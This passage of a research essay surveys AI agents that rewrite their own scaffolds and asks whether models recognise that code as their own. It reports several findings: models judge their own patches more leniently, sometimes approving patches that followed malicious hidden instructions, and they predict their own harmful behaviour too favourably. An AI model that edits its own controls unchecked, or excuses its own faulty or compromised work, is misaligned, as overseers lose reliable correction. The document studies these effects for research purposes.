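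Several recent systems link the editor more closely to the agent it edits than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, where one model chose the improvement and another wrote it. Their results give some evidence about the effects of shared habits and failure records, but very little about whether it matters that the editor knows the scaffold is its own.

### Writing a tool in the middle of a task

Live-SWE-agent, released in November 2025, edits its scaffold while solving a problem. It starts with little more than a language model and access to a shell, and the model can write more tools when they seem useful. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it doesn't need to be run on a benchmark first. It solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 45.8% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems.

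The agent acts through the shell, so a new tool is in practice a script that the model can run by name. Suppose the model has failed three times to change one line of a long file. It could write `replace.py`, which swaps one piece of text for another, and use it in the next command, whereas SICA's new tools became available only in the next version of the agent. If the script is faulty, the shell returns an error and the main loop continues.

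To use `replace.py`, the model needs to know where the script is and what inputs it takes, and both are already in the conversation. Deciding whether to write the script takes a little more self-description, because the model needs a record of the failed edits and a guess about how many similar edits remain.

### One model in both roles

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) has an agent edit its own scaffold, using the same frozen model and scaffold version that it uses to solve tasks. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, which range from software repair to bank customer service. A fresh session of the same agent then receives the complete records of those runs and edits the scaffold. The 49-line starting scaffold contains a short prompt, a shell tool and a loop.

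*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, but according to Xu, its editor only writes a plan, which a separate program applies. In Xu's system, the editor uses the same tool and loop as the solver, so a faulty edit can also interfere with later editing.

The editing prompt begins, "You are improving the agent harness that runs you." It adds that the edited version will run both the next tasks and the next editing session. The model therefore doesn't have to infer that the harness it is editing is its own. The model is also asked to keep notes in a file beside the code, recording whether earlier edits worked, what the new ones should achieve and which ideas have failed. The Hyperagents system had produced similar notes without being asked.

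The outer loop checks that the new version runs and stays within a limit on added lines, but it doesn't compare scores. A harmful edit stays in place until a later session notices it. These are the average scores on tasks that Xu kept out of the editing:

| Model | Starting scaffold | After five rounds | Scaffold built by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% (Claude Code) |
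| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% (Codex) |

The gains for GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are statistically significant, but the small gain for GLM-5.3-Flash is not. Sol's figure is the average of three runs that scored within a point of one another.

Many of the repairs were basic. The starting scaffold put the full output of every command into the prompt, so one broad search could exceed the model's input limit and end the task. All four models fixed this in the first round. On BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark not used in the editing, the fix helped raise Sol's score from 34% to 90%. On four other benchmarks that were also not used, Sol gained an average of only 1.6 points, which could be chance. A competent outside editor would probably have spotted the missing output limit in the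 logs too.

Luna had the same kind of records and the same prompt, and it made its scaffold much worse. In the first round, it added code that deletes older messages when a conversation grows long. Later runs took longer because the agent had lost information it needed, but Luna attributed this to the agent repeating useless attempts and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In 89 of 100 test runs on GAIA2, a benchmark set in simulated phone apps, the scaffold deleted the user's request after the agent had received it. Luna had all three possible advantages of a self-editor, but it lacked a correct third-person description of the fault, which was that the code deletes the user's request.

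One of Sol's more successful changes to the scaffold was to clear the conversation before a final check, leaving only the task and the files, and to call the model "the independent final reviewer". Sol argued in its notes that a model that can see the whole conversation tends to repeat its earlier reasoning when it checks an answer. On one question about official statistics, the agent had calculated 42,587 million euros. The reviewer found revised figures in a later bulletin and corrected the answer to 44,174 million. In another of the three runs, however, Sol added a similar review and then replaced it with a check in the original conversation.

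Xu did not try a different model as the editor. Letting Sol edit Luna's scaffold would probably cost less than $100 before the final tests, since solving Luna's training tasks cost $42 and Sol's editing sessions cost between $14 and $27 per run. If Sol found the deleted requests, that would mean skill at diagnosis mattered more than sharing Luna's tendencies.

### When a different model does the editing

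*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether it helps a model to edit its own scaffold. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B as solvers, and seven models, including these three, as editors. Each solver therefore worked with one scaffold edited by its own model and six edited by other models. All the editors received the same prompt, and they could change the solver's stored instructions and, on one benchmark, its prompts and memories, but not its control code.

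The choice of editor made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points. The smallest editor, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, a test of following stored procedures, with 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Opus. On one task, Opus kept omitting a filtering step and scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote instructions with the same steps in the same order, and either set raised Opus's score to 1.

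These averages combine each model's work for itself with its work for others, so they don't isolate the effect of shared habits, but they do limit its size. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, each solver's scores with the seven editors lay within 5.1 points of one another, so a solver's own model can't have beaten any other editor by more than that.

Other experiments have found that the editor's skill matters somewhat more. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) varied the solving and editing models separately, and stronger editors gave more reliable gains. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor raised held-out scores by 1.06 points with one scaffold and 0.05 with another. I suspect much of the variation depends on what the editor can change. A solver can ignore bad advice but not a routine that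 deletes its instructions, as Luna's routine did.

People usually let a model edit its own scaffold for convenience. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, point out that a capable coding agent can do the editing itself, so no one has to maintain a second model. They recommend an outside editor when the solver is small or specialised, which makes sense if editing mainly requires skill.

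### Learning from a relative's run

The Mendel Gödel Machine varies which records of past runs an agent studies when editing itself. It takes its search method from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which an agent edits itself after studying one failed run. The new system also lets an agent compare its own runs on two different tasks, or compare its run with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree on the same task.

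A simplified model explains why this should help. Suppose a task needs five parts of the scaffold to work and one of them is broken. One failure leaves five suspects, so an editor that picks a part at random has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. If the agent also fails a task that shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to one in two. A relative's success on the same task can also narrow the search, since the parts that the two agents share are less likely to be at fault. In general, the chance of a repair is

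```
P(repair) = s · (broken parts among the suspects / all suspects)
```

where s is the chance that the editor fixes a broken part once it has picked it. A misleading comparison could remove the real fault from the list, so the argument assumes that the evidence is sound.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model and 200 task evaluations per run, the results on a 60-task subset of Polyglot were:

| Evidence for the edits | Score |
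|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 50.8% |
| One failed run (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |
| One failed run, or own runs on two tasks | 74.6% |
| One failed run, or a relative's run on the same task | 79.7% |
| All three kinds | 93.2% |

Only the full version clearly stands out. The other three evolved agents scored within about three tasks of one another, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent's own records are more useful than a relative's. On SWE-bench Verified, the full version's lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine was also only three tasks out of 60.

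When an agent compares itself with a relative, it has to identify which of the two runs came from the code it is editing. Otherwise it would look for the fault in the wrong program. The system therefore labels one agent as the target and the other as the reference.

The finished scaffold also helped models that had not written it. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score of Qwen, which had written it, from 68.3% to 78.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 50.0% to 66.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%. The DeepSeek models had more room to improve, and they might have gained even more from scaffolds they had edited themselves.

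### Accepting an edit without a benchmark

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* describes a system, ELITE, that uses no failure records from benchmark tasks at all. Each generation works as follows:

1. The language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits, then proposes seven improvements.
2. The agent implements each improvement in a separate copy of its code.
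3. Scripts reject any copy that doesn't load, lacks a required function or changes forbidden files.
4. The agent studies the remaining copies and rebuilds the compatible improvements in a fresh copy of the original. If this version passes further checks, including a brief test of its main functions, it becomes the next agent.

In one generation, one copy reported whether a shell command had failed, and another could read very long outputs without stalling. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test command's output with the correct error code, which neither copy had done.

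The main comparison used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with three runs of each system:

| System | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two older systems used results from the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. They improved greatly on those tasks but hardly at all elsewhere. ELITE ran no SWE-bench Pro tasks during its search, yet it almost matched them on that benchmark and did better on the others. It took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 16 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

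ELITE has to commit to an edit before seeing how it affects performance, which is when a planning agent needs foresight. But in the integration step, the agent judges whether changes conflict, duplicate each other or leave something unfinished, much as a programmer would when reviewing someone else's code. It does this without estimating scores.

Some of these judgements do depend on how the model will behave later. One edit added a second model call to review each finished patch, which helps only if the model reviews well. On one task, the review removed three stray database files containing 15,710 lines.

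An agent's edits to itself don't always help. In one run, the score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted edits but fell after two of them. Of the seven copies behind the first accepted edit, six scored between 77% and 83%, and the other scored 3.3%. When the researchers removed the checks, the final agents averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Brief tests of whether the program works therefore seem to make accurate self-prediction much less necessary.

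Agents improved both with ELITE's third-person prompts and with Xu's second-person wording ("that runs you"), but the two systems differ in too many other ways to show whether the wording matters.

### Better scaffolds or more attempts?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, argue that researchers have measured many of these gains badly. Editing a scaffold over many rounds involves many attempts at the tasks, but they say researchers rarely compare it with giving the original agent the same number of attempts. They add that researchers often use the same benchmark tasks to guide the edits and to measure the result.

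To test the point about extra attempts, Wang and colleagues gave several methods a budget of five attempts per task. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models:

| Method | No test feedback | With test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
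| Editing one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Editing a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test feedback, the score is for one final answer per task. With feedback, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes its tests. In both columns, the best result came from a method that did not edit the scaffold. With feedback, editing one scaffold for all tasks raised the single-attempt score by only about two points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, so most of its apparent gain came from repeated attempts.

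The figures with feedback overstate everyday performance, because someone fixing a new bug rarely has a complete set of tests to choose the best attempt. But five independent attempts also came out ahead when the model had to choose the best one itself.

The second experiment addressed the reuse of tasks. Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks for editing, 10 for choosing the best version and the other 34 for the final test. The average score was 63.2% both before and after editing.

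Xu's experiment partly answers the criticism, because GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 66.7% to 84.7% on the held-out part of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The two studies used different models and editing procedures, which may explain why one found a large gain and the other none. However, Xu did not compare the edited scaffold with several attempts using the original, which leaves that objection unanswered.

Shah and Kathrotia instead propose editing scaffolds more carefully. They blame much of the overfitting on rewriting the whole scaffold at once, and recommend changing one module at a time and checking each change on separate tasks before accepting it. In their experiments on SWE-bench Lite, this worked better than full rewrites or adjusting prompts, and used far fewer tokens.

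Wang and colleagues also found that editing clearly beat retrying in long, unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, where scores reflect how efficiently an agent plays compared with people, they let the agent edit its memory, instructions and tools at any point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 this way, and 43.3 when it could only refine its play within the same budget of actions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 with editing and 21.1 without it. The agents wrote tools to help them explore and understand the games, and in one game Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

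An agent in the middle of a game is well placed to edit its own scaffold because it already has the game's history in its prompt and can use a new tool on the next move. An outside editor could have the same history, but someone would have to set it up to follow the game and return its edits in time. Wang and colleagues came close to this on EdgeBench, another set of games, by having a separate call to the same model revise the scaffold after every three submissions or every two hours. Average scores rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The researchers could test whether it helps for the editor and the agent to share habits by having each model revise the other's scaffold.

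## Whether the language model recognises the code as its own

A model could recognise a scaffold as its own even if the prompt never mentions the model, because while editing it, the model could work out that this code produced its prompt. If models routinely do this, the Darwin Gödel Machine's third-person prompts and the bare instruction in Hyperagents are weak evidence of how the model represents the code it edits.

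### Clues in the files

Besides the opening sentence of its prompt, the model in a hyperagent has several other clues that the code is its own. According to Mintlify, the script that launches the meta agent selects Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default, so the files include the model's name. The scaffold also saves the conversation to `chat_history.md`. If the model can open that log while it works, it may find the command it has just issued. Mintlify also says that the meta agent runs in a container that holds the repository, so a command that lists running processes might show a script launched from the folder the model is editing.

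Some clues about which model the code runs are misleading. The meta agent's class defaults to an OpenAI model, but the launch script overrides that default. If Claude read the class and skipped the script, it could conclude that the code runs a different model.

The clues also support different conclusions. Many programs call Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the name shows only that the code uses that model. The matching sentence is better evidence, but every copy of the scaffold contains it. Only the live log and the process list point to this particular run.

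A model can use its name as a clue only if it knows its name. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named the right model family every time, while GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half its answers. The models had more trouble with exact names, and GPT-5 once reasoned that "gpt-5" could not be real because OpenAI had not released it yet. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, and both answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but the models had no system prompt to correct it, and a scaffold may not supply one either.

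Models seem better at recognising what sort of situation they are in. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with 36 people on 13 abilities. The median model beat the human groups only at judging whether a text came from testing, deployment or some other stage. This ability could help a model guess that it is inside a coding agent, but not which copy of the agent it is in.

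### What the published logs contain

If models draw such conclusions, they may mention them in their logs. Zhang and colleagues have released the model outputs from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, and SICA's README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, describes a folder of improvement logs for each version of the agent. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the models call the code their own in these logs. The excerpts from SICA and Hyperagents discussed earlier contain no clear example.

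Any count of remarks in which a model calls the code its own would have to separate those that repeat the prompt's wording from those that the model inferred. A model whose prompt mentions "the agent harness that runs you" may write "my harness" just because of that phrase. A remark such as "this string matches the instruction I received" would be better evidence of recognition, because the model would have had to compare the file with its prompt. The absence of such remarks would be weak evidence against recognition, since a model can use a fact without writing it down.

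### Do models know their own writing?

A model might also recognise a scaffold by its style if an earlier version of the agent wrote it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which one it had written. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its summaries from those of people and the other two models. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it tended to prefer them.

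Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their sources and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary carried its own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2. The researchers use "self" to mean only the same underlying model, and they don't claim that it has any representation of itself.

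Later results were weaker. Bai and colleagues asked ten models to pick which of the ten had written a text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. With 500-word texts, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their answers, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Their reasoning often associated good writing with those families.

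St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflict in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. They tested 21 models on four kinds of writing, including code, and found that models tend to claim whichever text they think is better. A strong model therefore seems to recognise itself when its rival is weak, and a weak model claims its stronger rival's work. This preference doesn't explain all of the recognition, since they estimated from public leaderboard ratings that 21 of 23 model configurations would still beat chance when paired with an equally rated rival. But they did not control for length or correctness, so other surface cues could account for some of the remaining recognition.

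Researchers have also found signals of self-recognition inside the models. According to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier can use a model's internal activations to distinguish summaries the model wrote from summaries a person wrote. Controlling for length, capital letters and punctuation changed the classifier's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's predictions are more concentrated on a few likely words when it reads text it generated. The effect is weaker if the model wrote the text in a different persona, such as a pirate.

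Familiarity could explain both findings. A model usually generates words to which it assigns high probability, so it tends to predict its own writing easily. It could detect that a text is familiar without representing who wrote it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another mechanism, in which a model compares text with its own earlier internal states to check whether it intended to write that text. This might work within one conversation, but a model that opens a file in a new session has no earlier states to check.

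### When the writing is code

The most relevant experiment uses code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had five models write short Python programs for three benchmarks. They then showed each model one program at a time and asked whether it had written it. They scored the answers by

```
balanced accuracy = ½ · [ P("yes" | own code) + P("no" | other code) ]
```

Two-thirds of the programs came from other models, so a model that always answered "no" would be right two-thirds of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. GPT-5 did not answer "yes" for any of 1,668 programs. Across the five models and three benchmarks, balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%.

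When Barkhordar and Thapa showed the models two programs at once, some did much better and others much worse than chance. They then removed comments, documentation and type annotations, gave local variables neutral names, and asked again:

| Model and rival | How often its own program was longer | Correct, original code | Correct, stripped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
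| Gemini 2.5 Flash against GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 against GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% | 56.5% |

Most of the models seem to have picked the longer, better documented program as their own. A classifier trained to identify the author was right about 94% of the time on GPT-5's pairs with Grok, so the stripped code still contained evidence of its author, which GPT-5 did not use.

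Claude Haiku's favouritism also disappeared when the code was stripped. It had judged its own program better than DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini had chosen Claude's program in 63% of the same pairs. With stripped code, both chose Claude's program slightly less than half the time, so Claude had apparently been favouring documentation.

These programs averaged 7 to 20 lines, much shorter than a scaffold, and GPT-5 was the only flagship model tested. Newer models may do better, especially with training.

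For self-identification, a language model has to represent the code as running it, whoever wrote the code. Even perfect recognition of authorship would not show that it does this. People wrote the first version of each scaffold, so a model could correctly answer "I did not write this" about the code that is running it. It could also recognise a sorting routine unrelated to its scaffold as its own work.

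### Judging a patch that carries the model's name

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come closest to a relabelling test in *Self-Attribution Bias*, although their models judge code instead of rewriting it. They asked ten models to rate patches and other actions, and varied how they presented the same patch. Telling a model that it or another model had written an insecure patch usually changed its average risk rating by less than half a point out of ten.

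The position of the patch in the conversation mattered much more. Models were more lenient when the patch appeared as their own earlier reply than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. In another, models almost always rated working patches above broken ones in a new conversation (a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance), but the score fell to 0.89 when they wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the patch, so models may have recognised their work or found it familiar.

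An agent that reads its scaffold through a tool receives the existing code as a tool result, but its new edits are part of its own replies. It may therefore be too lenient with those edits, even if it judges the existing code fairly. GPT-5.6 Sol's "independent final reviewer" starts without the earlier conversation, which should reduce this bias.

Labels have a much larger effect when there is little else to go on. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to match "GPT" or "Gemini" with positive and negative words. With no identity in the system prompt, 53% of its answers favoured GPT. That rose to 94% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. The label may have mattered more here because a patch has visible faults, whereas this task offers little besides the two names. GPT-4o favoured whichever model the prompt said it was, even when that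 was false, so a change in behaviour after a label is not evidence of recognition.

### What the belief could add to an edit

A model might represent a scaffold as its own and still edit it exactly as it would edit another team's. Believing the code is its own can improve the edit only if the model connects the code with information about itself that is missing from the third-person records. That information could be about a problem in the current session, such as the truncated prompt in the `improve.py` example, or about the model's habits.

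Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found little sign that models have private knowledge of their own behaviour. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Each model then saw the test questions and predicted how often it would behave in a given way. These predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the model's actual behaviour. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35.

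A model's earlier results helped, but a separate analyst model made better use of them than the model itself, achieving a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. Asking in the first person also made the answers more flattering. Models that had not seen the test questions estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. An editor that identified with a scaffold might therefore overlook its faults.

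These evaluations did not cover the habits that matter most to a coding agent, such as how a model uses an editing tool. There is also some contrary evidence. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) finds that success in a task about the model's own knowledge was correlated with reasoning in the first person instead of the second, though the wording may not have caused the success.

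### A relabelling test with a twin scaffold

There seems to be no published relabelling test of an agent that rewrites its scaffold. A good test would separate what researchers tell the model about whether the code is its own from whether it actually is. The model would always edit a copy of the same scaffold, A, with the same records of past failures. It would run in A in half the trials and in a twin scaffold in the rest. The twin would have the same tools and control flow but different file names and reworded prompts, so that nothing in the code being edited matched the model's own prompt. Researchers would first check that the model edits unrelated programs equally well in both scaffolds.

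Each half would have three versions of the prompt. One would include "this program is running you", another would attribute the program to another team's agent, and the third would do neither. The researchers would measure how many edited agents still work and how well they do on new tasks. They would also copy each finished session and, in the copy, ask the model which program had produced its instructions. The answer would show whether the model believed the prompt's description of the program, and asking only after the edit would keep the question from influencing it.

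The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Editor runs in A | Editor runs in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition makes no difference | Same results with every label | Same results as in A |
| The words "running you" have an effect by themselves | Results change with the label | Results change by the same amount |
| Recognising the code helps | "Running you" gives better results than "another team" | "Running you" doesn't help, or misleads the model |
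| Matching style or wording helps without recognition | Better results than in the twin with every label | Worse results than in A with every label |

The main evidence would come from comparing results across the labels, because the researchers assign them at random. Comparing sessions in which the model did and didn't recognise the code would be less reliable, since a model that notices the match may just be reading more carefully.

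If half the edited agents normally work, as in the full Darwin Gödel Machine run, the test would need about 390 edits in each of its six conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. The 20 trials per wording whose cost was estimated earlier for SICA would reveal only a very large effect. Checking whether an agent still works costs much less than running a full benchmark.

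### Keeping the editor ignorant

A scaffold can improve without its editor identifying with it. Robeyns and colleagues don't count Meta Agent Search as self-improving, because a separate agent does the editing, but the designs still improved. Most of the editors that Lin and colleagues tested were also different models from the solver, so it would have been false for them to identify the solver as themselves.

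Hiding a scaffold from the model that runs in it is harder. Deleting "you" from the prompt would leave most of the clues in place. The outer loop would also have to run the editor in a separate container, so that the process list contained no clues. It would need to withhold the live log, replace model names and file paths with placeholders, and remove comments such as "recursively self-improves". It would also have to reword the editor's prompt so that no sentence matched the target, and restore the original names before testing the edited agent.

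*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that uses forty one-word replies to identify which of 94 models is answering, and is right 92.5% of the time. This shows that models have recognisable habits even in very short answers. An outside program identifies the model by comparing its replies with stored answers, so the result doesn't show that a model could identify itself, though a stronger model might learn to spot its own habits in a scaffold.

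It would be useful to add decoys. The outer loop could give the editor ten disguised scaffolds of the same general kind, only one of which was running the editor. Even if the model guessed that one of them was its own, it would be unable to tell which, like Lewis's gods.

The disguise would remove useful information. A model's name helps an editor choose settings that the model accepts, and comments explain why earlier versions made certain changes. The outer loop could supply much of this in the third person, for example by stating the model's input limit. Rewording the target's prompts would be riskier, because they are part of the program under repair and a small change could hide the fault.

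The editor also could not learn about the target from problems in its current session, though good logs could make up for this when editing happens between tasks. An agent like Live-SWE-agent would lose much more, because the model has to know that a new tool is available in its current session.
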